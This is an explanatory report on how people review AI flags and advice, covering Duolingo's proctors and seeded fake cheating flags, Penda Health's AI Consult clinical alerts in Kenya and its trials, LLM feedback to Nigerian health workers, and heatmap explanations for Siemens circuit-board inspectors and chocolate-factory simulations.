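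The fall from 50 to 29 may not be entirely due to the new guidelines. The studies were five months apart, and Belzak and colleagues did not randomly assign proctors to the old or new version. Duolingo's manual describes weekly quizzes for proctors and retraining for those whose decisions are unusual, so proctors might have improved anyway. The model's average scores for the two sets of sessions were very similar, which makes it less likely that the second set was easier. A better test would give half the proctors the new guidelines and compare both halves over the same weeks.

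The fake flags were probably also easier to reject than real false flags. The model had given these sessions average scores of about −6.2 and −6.4 on a log-odds scale, which, taken at face value, is about a 0.2% probability of copying. A real false flag comes from a session that scored high because the person typed unusually, and that person may look unusual on video too. Someone who hunts for each key, for example, will pause in odd places and keep glancing down. Proctors might therefore uphold more than 29 of the 100.

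According to the manual, however, at least two proctors review each session independently, and a senior proctor or manager reviews it again if necessary. If an accusation required two proctors to make the same mistake independently, the 50 would fall to 25 and the 29 to about 8. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both proctors see the same flag and video.

It's also unclear how common double review is. TOEFL Resources, a website about English tests, reports that Duolingo staff gave a different account in an online question session, saying that 90% of tests get one proctor and about 10% get two. The two accounts may describe different periods. Test takers can also appeal some results within 72 hours, which may correct some remaining errors. The estimate of 29 is therefore rough and could be too high or too low.

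### Differences between nationalities

Rejection rates differed greatly between groups of test takers, which the averages don't show. Belzak and colleagues compared the three largest groups in their data, counting American, Canadian and French test takers together as Western.

| Test takers | Sessions in each study | Fake flags rejected, original guidelines | Fake flags rejected, revised guidelines | p-value for the change |
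|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 25 and 30 | 68% | 87% | 0.104 |
| Chinese | 28 and 17 | 18% | 71% | 0.001 |
| Indian | 15 and 19 | 40% | 58% | 0.303 |

Under the original guidelines, proctors upheld 82% of the fake flags on Chinese test takers and 32% of those on Western test takers. This gap was statistically significant (p < 0.001) despite the small number of sessions. Under the revised guidelines, the gap between Chinese and Western test takers was no longer significant, but the gap between Indian and Western test takers was significant (p = 0.029).

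The groups are too small to say much about the remaining gaps. Only the improvement for Chinese test takers was clearly more than chance. The paper's discussion also describes the improvement for Western test takers as significant, but its results do not support that.

One possible reason for the gaps is that most proctors come from different parts of the world than these test takers. About 46% of proctors are from the Americas and 24% from Europe, compared with 13% from Asia. In *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025) found that proctors were less likely to report violations by people of similar nationality to their own than violations by others. Gender and age made no such difference. Their results tentatively suggested that decisions based on AI signals might be less prone to this bias than those based on human judgement alone.

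The fake flags cast doubt on that last point, because every decision in the experiment started from an AI signal and the gaps were still very large. But the experiment did not compare proctors of different nationalities, so it doesn't establish that the mismatch caused the gaps. Vague criteria may also have contributed, since what counts as an "unusual" body movement depends on who is judging, while a phone on the desk looks much the same whoever put it there.

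To their credit, Duolingo's own researchers have published results showing that its test does not eliminate proctor bias, contrary to a claim on the company's blog.

A fairer model would not make the whole process fair if proctors still upheld false flags at different rates for different groups. *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective with Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security* (Fauss and Choi, 2025) proposes a method that limits the false alarm rate in each group of test takers. Suppose a detector of this kind flags exactly 1% of honest sessions in every group. At the rejection rates in the first study, 10,000 honest sessions in each group would lead to 82 false accusations against Chinese test takers, 60 against Indian test takers and 32 against Western test takers. To check whether the process is fair, the company has to multiply the model's false positive rate by the share of false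 flags that proctors uphold, separately for each group.

### What agreement rates cannot measure

The fake flags are an example of seeded test cases, which have known answers and which an organisation secretly adds to the normal workload to measure how operators review. Most organisations instead record how often operators agree with one another or with the software (the agreement rate), because this requires no special cases.

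Ortmann Lee reported that Duolingo's proctors consistently scored above 90% on accuracy measures, yet accepted half the fake flags. Both can be true if the measures reward agreement with other proctors. Duolingo's manual describes a calibration tool that gives proctors the same sessions and treats the majority's decision as the correct answer. If nine out of ten proctors uphold a false flag, such a tool marks those nine as correct and the tenth as wrong.

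Agreement with the software is as weak a measure as the override rate, since one is the reverse of the other. Duolingo has cited about 90% of proctors agreeing with its plagiarism detector as an example of how AI tools made decisions more objective. The tools may have done so, but high agreement doesn't show that proctors reliably reject false flags. Under the original guidelines, proctors accepted 91% of genuine copy-typing flags and half of the fake ones.

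A complete set of seeded cases would include cheating as well as honest sessions, with and without flags.

| | With a flag | Without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Honest session | How often proctors uphold false flags | How often they accuse honest people unprompted |
| Session with known cheating | How often they dismiss true flags | How often they miss what the model missed |

Duolingo's experiment covered only the top left cell. The top right cell would supply the missing comparison group, and the bottom row would settle the argument over genuine flags and reveal errors of omission. Similarly, airport baggage screening software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately afterwards whether they caught the threat.

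Measuring reviewers accurately also matters for training the next version of the model. Ortmann Lee warned that companies often record operators' decisions as correct answers and train the model on them. If proctors uphold false flags, this training reinforces the model's mistakes and increases its confidence in them.

Even a careful proctor can produce misleading data when given the wrong question. Duolingo used to alert proctors that its system had detected headphones, which the exam forbids, and ask whether to flag the session. If the test taker was wearing a hearing aid, the proctor would reasonably answer "no", and the model would be trained as if nothing resembling headphones had been there. Ortmann Lee described a better design, with separate questions about whether the detection was correct and whether there was a violation.

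### What seeded test cases cost

Seeded cases take up reviewers' time. Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and proctors uphold about half of all false flags. A hundred seeded cases would take 25 hours and measure the average error rate to within about 10 percentage points. Measuring each of 50 proctors that precisely would take 5,000 cases and 1,250 hours. Seeded cases are therefore more practical for testing a set of guidelines than for ranking individual proctors.

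Seeded cases also change the work they are used to measure. If 82 of every 100 flags the AI raises are correct and the company adds 25 fake ones, the share of correct flags falls from 82% to about 66%. Proctors who notice may start rejecting more flags, including correct ones. A company that only wants to measure proctors' work should use few seeded cases, while one that wants to keep proctors alert might use more.

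Some workplaces can't run such tests safely. In a live control room, a false alarm could prompt an operator to shut down a plant that is working normally. Duolingo could use old recordings because its proctors work after the exam, and the scores were already final.

The effect on trust is harder to estimate. Proctors who discover that their employer has been giving them fake flags may feel spied on, particularly if the results affect their jobs, and may start trying to spot the tests instead of the cheating. An employer can reduce this risk by announcing in advance that some cases will be tests, without identifying them, and by using the results to improve the guidelines before using them to judge anyone. The announcement also gives proctors a good reason to look for evidence, since any flag might be fake.

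## An AI error checker in Kenyan clinics

Duolingo's proctors believed too many false flags. Clinicians at Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, seem to have had the opposite problem with AI Consult, a tool that reads their notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. They did not act on many valid warnings. The clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, spend a year as supervised interns and then treat patients of all ages, often with no doctor to consult.

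### From a button to a background check

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. A clinician clicked a button in the patient's electronic record, chose a topic such as the treatment plan, and received comments from a large language model. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

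In *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues found that clinicians used the tool in 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, with the share rising from 4% to 47% over those months. They also pointed out that overconfident clinicians won't consult a tool that works only on request.

Penda's staff audited 100 of the first version's responses and found none unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later review, in which physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Clinicians fully removed a risk from their own first notes in 118 visits and changed nothing in 62% of visits. If 7.8% of responses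 were harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 would be less than one in a thousand, so the physicians probably applied a stricter standard than Penda's staff.

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically when a clinician moves on after recording the main complaint, the examination notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines, and again when the clinician changes something. In the 2025 study it ran seven or eight times per visit. Each time, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions that include Kenyan guidelines, Penda's own procedures and examples of good warnings. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

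| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell that opens a comment | Nothing |
| Red | Safety-critical concern | A pop-up | Acknowledge it, but not change anything |

The colour is an anomaly flag, and the comment usually contains a suggestion. No colour triggers an automated decision, because the clinician's plan stands unless the clinician changes it.

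OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells, which indicate anaemia, but whose clinician had diagnosed only tonsillitis. AI Consult pointed out the anaemia and suggested looking for a cause, such as iron deficiency or chronic disease. The clinician added "Iron Deficiency Anemia" to the diagnoses. This was probably an improvement, but the final notes list no new tests, so the clinician seems to have assumed that iron deficiency was the cause.

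Yellow notices can matter too. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. His heart rate was high, so she got a yellow notice to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the notice, she says, the boy would have gone home.

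### When to check and when to interrupt

A warning should come after the clinician has finished the relevant notes but before they tell the patient the plan. Penda first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward about changing it. The developers therefore made the check run when the clinician moves on from a field in the record.

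In testing, acknowledging an alert could start a loop. A clinician might be halfway through the examination notes when a red alert appeared about the vital signs. Clicking to acknowledge it triggered a check of the current field, which sent the half-written notes to the model. The model flagged them as incomplete, another red alert appeared, and acknowledging that one triggered another check. Engineers fixed this by no longer letting an acknowledgement trigger a check.

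Some problems appeared only in real clinics. The software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so Penda's engineers had to rewrite part of it. Some clinicians also wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so warnings about those medicines came too late to be much use. Penda coached them to type during the visit, which was a big change for some.

The developers also had to decide what should trigger a red alert. The control-room detector described earlier had a numerical threshold, but AI Consult has none, so Penda adjusted it by rewriting the instructions and adding examples of each colour. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert, because a clinician can't safely choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. Missing details of the patient's history had set off too many red alerts, so Penda made the tool more lenient about those. The requests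 for more history were not unreasonable, but to meet them all, clinicians would have had to change drastically how they took notes. Early on, the tool also warned about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

Penda's first design for this version had only red pop-ups. The developers added yellow for moderate concerns, and the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning was coming.

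Tiers reduce alert fatigue by letting the tool show a concern without interrupting the clinician. Suppose the model raises 100 concerns in a day. It assigns fairly high confidence to 30, of which 21 are right, and low confidence to the other 70, of which 21 are also right. If every concern causes a pop-up, the clinician gets 100 interruptions, and 42% are worthwhile. If the tool shows only the 30 high-confidence concerns, 70% of the interruptions are worthwhile, but the clinician doesn't see half the real problems. If the other 70 appear as yellow notices instead, the clinician still gets only 30 interruptions and can find the remaining 21 problems by opening the notices.

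This works only if clinicians open some yellow notices and red alerts are fairly rare. Red alerts were common at Penda. The software also ran silently for clinicians who didn't have the tool, and in 45% to 50% of visits at least one of their first drafts would have triggered a red alert. That is far fewer alerts than in a control room alarm flood, but it would mean a compulsory pop-up for nearly every second patient. In a survey, some clinicians with the tool still complained of too many alerts.

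### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although the two groups in their paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover the period from 1 March, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool.

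| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

The tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, a fall of about 7 percentage points. Given the relative reduction, this implies that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

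The raters often disagreed with one another about whether a visit contained an error. That adds noise, but it wouldn't produce an improvement by itself. A more serious concern is that the raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones (about 600 characters against 490 by the end). Those clinicians also spent longer on each visit (a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

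Clinicians may also have learned from using the tool. The share of visits in which any part was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a gain in skill, but clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that the software flags less often. Switching the tool off for a few weeks and having a doctor re-examine some of the patients would help to separate the two explanations.

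### Unheeded alerts as an uptake problem

Penda tracked how often clinicians left a visit "in red", meaning at least one part of the record was still red at its final check. At first this happened in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, so displaying the alerts made hardly any difference. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, found them generally good, and concluded that clinicians needed persuading.

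From March, respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Penda also told clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how these compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% in this period, compared with 4% in the first month. Coaching probably explains some of the improvement, but Penda had also fixed the slow responses by then.

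The left-in-red rate counts every unheeded alert as a failure, but the clinician may have missed the alert, ignored it or had a good reason to disagree. The physicians' ratings give some idea of how often the final colour matched a real error.

| Part of the visit | Errors when left red | Errors when left yellow | Errors when left green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
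| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

A red result meant a higher risk of error, except for tests, where the colours weren't useful to clinicians. But the raters found no meaningful diagnostic error in more than half of the visits where the diagnosis alert stayed red. One clinician complained that the tool gave red alerts for injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Ranking clinicians by how rarely they leave a red alert encourages them to follow the tool in cases like this. Duolingo's agreement rates have a similar weakness.

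A better approach would be to have a doctor review a sample of the visits where the alert stayed red, and coach clinicians only where the alert was right. A third of the treatment plans with a green tick contained an error, so a clinician who takes the tick as approval will leave such errors uncorrected.

Unheeded alerts can be serious. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and two involved deaths. One of the patients who died was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool. The software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. But this was early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. None of the 12 reports attributed harm to the tool's advice.

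### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients also did better. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Interviewers phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported events.

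Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, and an odds ratio below 1 favours the tool. The raw ratio was about 1.08, and the adjusted ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment changed the direction of the result, but neither ratio shows a real difference.

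Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it probably occurred because they randomised clinicians rather than patients, which left the groups very uneven at individual clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how uneven groups can reverse a result.

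| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined results look worse with it because most patients with the tool went to the clinic where failures were more common. The trial's statistical model corrects for this by giving each clinic its own underlying failure rate. It does the same for each clinician, so one busy clinician with many failures doesn't dominate the result.

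The researchers were right to adjust, and they used the adjusted ratio as their main result. But the result changes direction with the adjustment, so it depends heavily on the model and calls for extra caution. The model also pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the fact that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favour the tool is weaker support than it sounds. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is the adjusted reduction in the odds. The group with the tool had eight more failures than the group without it.

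### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

As part of the trial, physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, a combined 92%. They were neutral about 40 and considered 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. The paper's flow diagram shows that clinicians hadn't fully followed the advice in nearly all of the 716 cases, so that figure isn't evidence that they gave in to bad advice.

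| What the clinician did | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 |

At most 15 of these cases look like automation bias in which clinicians followed an alert completely, although some of the advice they partly followed may also have been bad. By contrast, 701 look like under-reliance. If the panel was right, a design that made Penda's clinicians more sceptical of red alerts would have made things worse.

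But the panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly. Its members could see the AI's advice, and a sensible-sounding recommendation can make any other choice look wrong. They considered 92% of the outright refusals unjustified. The raters in the 2025 study, who saw no alerts, found errors in 46% of visits left red for diagnosis and 68% of those left red for treatment. The two groups answered different questions, but the gap suggests that the true share of mistaken refusals is lower than 92%.

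Sound advice may also not be worth following in full. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations seldom wrong, but helpful about half the time. The alert about anaemia contained several recommendations, including a new diagnosis and more tests. A clinician who added the diagnosis but skipped the tests, perhaps because the patient couldn't pay for them, would count as partly following it. Clinicians partly followed the advice in 573 of the 1,000 cases, so it would help to know which recommendations they dropped and why. Penda could put the most important action first and let clinicians who decline it give a reason with one click.

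Unlike some experiments with doctors, neither study planted errors in the advice, so they provide little evidence of how well clinicians would spot a bad recommendation.

### Why better decisions may not improve outcomes

The panel also rated notes from 2,000 visits in the trial. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. These improvements might not have reduced treatment failures for several reasons.

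Most patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. Suppose the tool prevents 72 treatment errors in every 1,000 visits, as the 2025 study implies, and one error in 50 leads to a treatment failure within two weeks. The tool would then prevent between one and two failures per 1,000 visits, from a baseline of about 20. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 20 to 10. Detecting a fall from 20 to 15 would take between four and five times as many patients. Detecting an effect on rarer events such as hospitalisation and death could take more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

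Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear, because untreated high blood pressure may do its damage years later. A patient's return to a clinic is an imperfect sign of bad care. In the 2025 study, patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). Patients may therefore be less satisfied when a clinician rightly refuses antibiotics.

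The comparison group may have benefited from AI as well. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in largely the same clinics, and many of the clinicians had probably already used a version of the tool. If using the tool builds lasting habits, some clinicians in the comparison group would have kept those habits while working without it.

Alternatively, the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. The trial measured some decisions that don't depend on how well a note reads, and found no clear improvement. Clinicians diagnosed new cases of high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. They used antibiotics correctly for 42% of feverish patients with the tool and 46% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

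The tool might still be worth having. It cost four cents per patient in the trial, and average spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower. At that price, it wouldn't need to prevent many failures, provided it doesn't cause rare harms that a trial of this size would miss.

### Better notes without better care

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the quality of notes from the quality of care. Community health workers in Kano, Nigeria, examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The health workers' plans did not affect treatment.

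The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of cases and changed their prescriptions in 54%. Academic physicians read the notes for 59 selected patients, and the share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had seen those patients found no significant improvement. Across the larger group, these physicians noticed slightly fewer missing medicines, but also more tests that were unlikely to be useful.

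The academic physicians had more training, so they may have recognised long-term risks that the others overlooked, particularly from high blood pressure. But laboratory tests didn't show much benefit either. The feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia, and only one was positive. In another case, the model advised confirming that a malaria test was positive before treatment. The health worker removed the test and kept the medicine, and the patient did have malaria.

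The health workers followed good advice only slightly more often than bad. The model made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. About half would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and health workers followed about 37% of these. A third would have moved it further away, and they followed 34% of those. Another AI model classified the recommendations, and a physician's plan isn't always the best one. Still, these figures give little support to the idea that a person in the loop will filter out bad advice.

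The Nigerian results may not apply to Penda, whose clinicians had more training and used a different tool that colour-coded its advice by importance. Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have far surpassed. A current model would probably give fewer irrelevant or harmful recommendations, but it would still depend on what the clinician writes down. When Abaluck and colleagues gave their model the physician's observations instead of the health worker's, its advice on laboratory tests improved, but its advice on prescriptions did not measurably improve. It still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

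## Defect suggestions for factory inspectors, with and without explanations

The health workers in Nigeria followed good recommendations only slightly more often than bad ones. One popular idea for helping operators tell the difference is to show them the evidence behind the advice. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with workers who inspected circuit boards at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland.

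### The inspection task

The experiment took place in the summer of 2021, and the results cover 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Each had 35 minutes to inspect photographs of 200 boards, or about ten seconds per board, for a total of 9,600 assessments. Twenty-eight of the boards had faults, such as a missing or incorrect component. The worker saw each photograph next to a picture of a faultless board of the same type, and clicked "approve" or "reject".

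The software gave each board a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). A score below 90 was in effect a suggestion to reject the board. The researchers told workers that such a score meant a defect was more likely, and that the software could make mistakes. They did not say how often it made them.

The researchers randomly assigned 22 workers to see the score alone and 26 to see it with a heatmap, a coloured layer over the photograph that showed where the software had detected a possible defect. Both groups saw the same scores, so the heatmap was the only difference in the help they received.

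### How software computes a heatmap

The Siemens software was built without examples of defects. It used 50 photographs of defect-free boards of each type and measured how closely a new photograph resembled them. The measure, called structural similarity, compares local patterns instead of individual pixels. It equals 1 for identical images and is lower the more they differ.

Suppose the software divides a photograph into 100 patches. On an intact board, every patch has a similarity of 0.98 to the same patch in the earlier photographs. On a board with a missing component, 99 patches still have a similarity of 0.98 and one has 0.30, so the average barely drops, to 0.973. Stretching the scale to run from 0 to 100 makes the difference visible, but the worker still doesn't know where on the board to look. A heatmap shows the similarity of each patch separately, with close matches in blue and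 poor matches in yellow or red, so the patch with the missing component stands out.

This method works because all defect-free boards of one type look alike. Healthy chests vary, so the researchers used a neural network trained on more than 200,000 X-rays for a parallel experiment with radiologists, and explained its output with a method called Grad-CAM. The network converts an X-ray into a coarse grid of learned features. Grad-CAM estimates how much the network's output for "lung lesion" would change if each feature became stronger, and colours the places on the X-ray where the most influential features appear.

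Although the two kinds of map look similar, a red area on the circuit board means that the board differs from sound ones there, while a red area on the X-ray means that the area influenced the network, perhaps for a bad reason. The X-ray map also depends on the method used to produce it. When Senoner and colleagues applied two other methods to the same network, their maps had average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63 with the Grad-CAM maps.

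### Results at Siemens

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty boards a worker rejected and the share of sound boards they approved. A worker who approved everything would judge 86% of the boards correctly but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Faulty boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
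| Correct AI assessments followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong AI assessments overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Typical time per board | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds | |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) without slowing workers down. Nineteen of the 26 workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone.

The AI wrongly assessed only five of the 200 boards, giving low scores to three sound ones and high scores to two faulty ones. The 22 workers with the score alone accepted 15 of the 110 wrong assessments they faced between them, while the 26 workers with heatmaps accepted four of 130. That is an improvement of about half a board per worker. At Siemens, the heatmap mostly reduced under-reliance. Of the 195 boards the AI had assessed correctly, workers with the score alone overruled it on about 13 each, and workers with heatmaps on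 about three.

Experienced inspectors made about 13 errors each when they saw the AI's suggestions without heatmaps, and about three when they saw them with heatmaps. The AI alone made five. This is one of the few cases where people working with an AI did better than either would probably have done alone, although the experiment had no group of workers without AI to confirm it.

The workers with heatmaps and the AI each found about 26 of the 28 faulty boards, but they rarely missed the same ones. Together, these workers approved a faulty board about 51 times, and the AI had also missed the board in at most four of those cases. In the others, the AI scored the board below 90 and the worker approved it anyway. Siemens could catch most of these errors by having a second person check every low-scoring board that the first one approves. This would have added 125 checks to the experiment's 5,200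 assessments, and about two in five of the rechecked boards would have been faulty.

Senoner and colleagues left eight workers out of the main results, six of them because they ran out of time. Five of those six saw only the score, without the heatmap. The heatmap's advantage was about 8.1 points with all eight included, so the exclusions don't explain it. Siemens funded one of the researchers.

A more serious limitation is that 14% of the boards were faulty, which is more than inspectors normally see, so it is unclear how large the benefit would be in daily factory work. Senoner and colleagues argue that the high rate hardly matters because both groups saw the same boards, but that only makes the comparison between the groups fair. In the study, nine out of ten boards with low scores were faulty. If one board in 1,000 were faulty, the same software would give low scores to about 183 of 10,000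 boards, and only nine of those would be faulty. Heatmaps might then be most useful for helping workers dismiss false flags quickly, or workers might stop looking at them.

The researchers repeated the task online with 430 people who were not inspectors. Average balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score, and 87.6% with both the score and the heatmap. The heatmap helped these people almost as much as it helped the workers, but they still did much worse than the AI alone.

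### When the highlighting is wrong

The Siemens experiment didn't vary the quality of the heatmaps. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, came close to doing so in two simulations of a chocolate factory, each with 30 participants from a university pool. On each trial, participants read whether the AI had classified a mould of 81 chocolate bars as faulty, then had five seconds to look at the mould and decide. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the bar where the AI had supposedly found the fault.

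Instead of using a real AI, the researchers wrote the messages and positioned the boxes themselves so that they could control every kind of error. The message and any box were both correct in 70% of trials. The second experiment used only small fractures, the hardest fault to see, and produced these error rates.

| The simulated AI's output | Participants' errors without boxes | Participants' errors with boxes |
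|---|---|---|
| Real fault reported, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Real fault reported, box on a sound bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault missed, no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Sound mould passed, no box | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Fault reported in a sound mould, box on a sound bar | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. Over all trials, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and average decision time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds.

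In the second row, the message was correct but the box was in the wrong place. Anyone who believed the message would have made no errors, but many participants looked in the box, found a good chocolate bar and concluded that the whole mould was fine. Eye-tracking supports this account. When the box was in the wrong place, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box, and they looked at the fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. The bad explanation led them to reject good advice, whereas the usual worry is that explanations will make operators too trusting.

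The boxes reduce errors overall as long as fewer than about 55% of them are misplaced, and in the experiment 18% were. When the AI correctly reported a fault, boxes in the right place prevented about 31 errors per 100 faults, and boxes in the wrong place caused about 25 per 100. The 55% threshold assumes that people would react to each box in the same way however often the boxes were wrong, which is doubtful. Also, two thirds of the moulds contained a fault, far more than in most factories, and the participants were not trained inspectors.

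### Evidence from 68 studies

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of maps that highlight the parts of an image an AI relied on. Of the 47 studies that compared people with and without the maps, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. These counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. The counts also don't reflect the size of the effects, so they don't show whether the maps help on balance.

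The maps most consistently helped people who were checking the AI itself, such as developers looking for signs that a model relied on misleading features. Even then, people couldn't always tell from the maps whether the AI had used the content of an image or its caption. The maps helped less often when people had to classify the image themselves. Medical experts usually did no better with them, and neither did experts looking for mines in sonar images. In one study, people guessed ages from photographs of faces, and maps of the relevant features didn't help. This makes sense, because people can already see features such as wrinkles, and the difficulty is estimating an age from them.

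Müller concludes that heatmaps are useful when the main question is where something is, which fits both factory experiments. A missing component is obvious once a worker looks at the right spot and compares it with the picture of a defect-free board. However, at least 62% of the reviewed studies used laypeople, only 9% used subject experts, and barely half reported statistical tests. The review is good evidence that heatmaps don't reliably help, but weaker evidence about experienced inspectors.

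### When an explanation makes checking faster

Fok and Weld, cited by Müller, suggest that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Verifying the answer also has to take less effort than redoing the task, or the operator might as well ignore the AI. In the second chocolate experiment, participants took 3.2 seconds to judge a mould that the AI had correctly called faulty, but only 1.2 seconds when a box marked the fault. They could see the fracture themselves, so they didn't need to trust the AI.

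To verify that a mould is sound, a person has to search all 81 bars, with no box to show them where to start. Boxes saved only about 0.2 seconds on moulds that the AI had correctly passed, and did not reduce errors on moulds where it had missed a fault. Highlighting helps an inspector check the software's suggestions to reject a board, but is much less help in finding defects that the software missed. A company worried about missed defects needs another safeguard, such as fully inspecting a random sample of the boards with high scores.

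In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) warn of "explanation fatigue" and recommend leaving out redundant explanations. Their paper draws on workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology firms rather than an experiment, but the advice seems sensible. A factory could show the heatmap only for low scores, where there is a specific claim to check.

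### When an explanation only persuades

The radiology experiment shows how an explanation can improve results without making people better at spotting bad advice. Senoner and colleagues asked 113 American radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Radiologists who saw heatmaps had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's score and 82.2% for the AI alone. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain came from fewer false positives.

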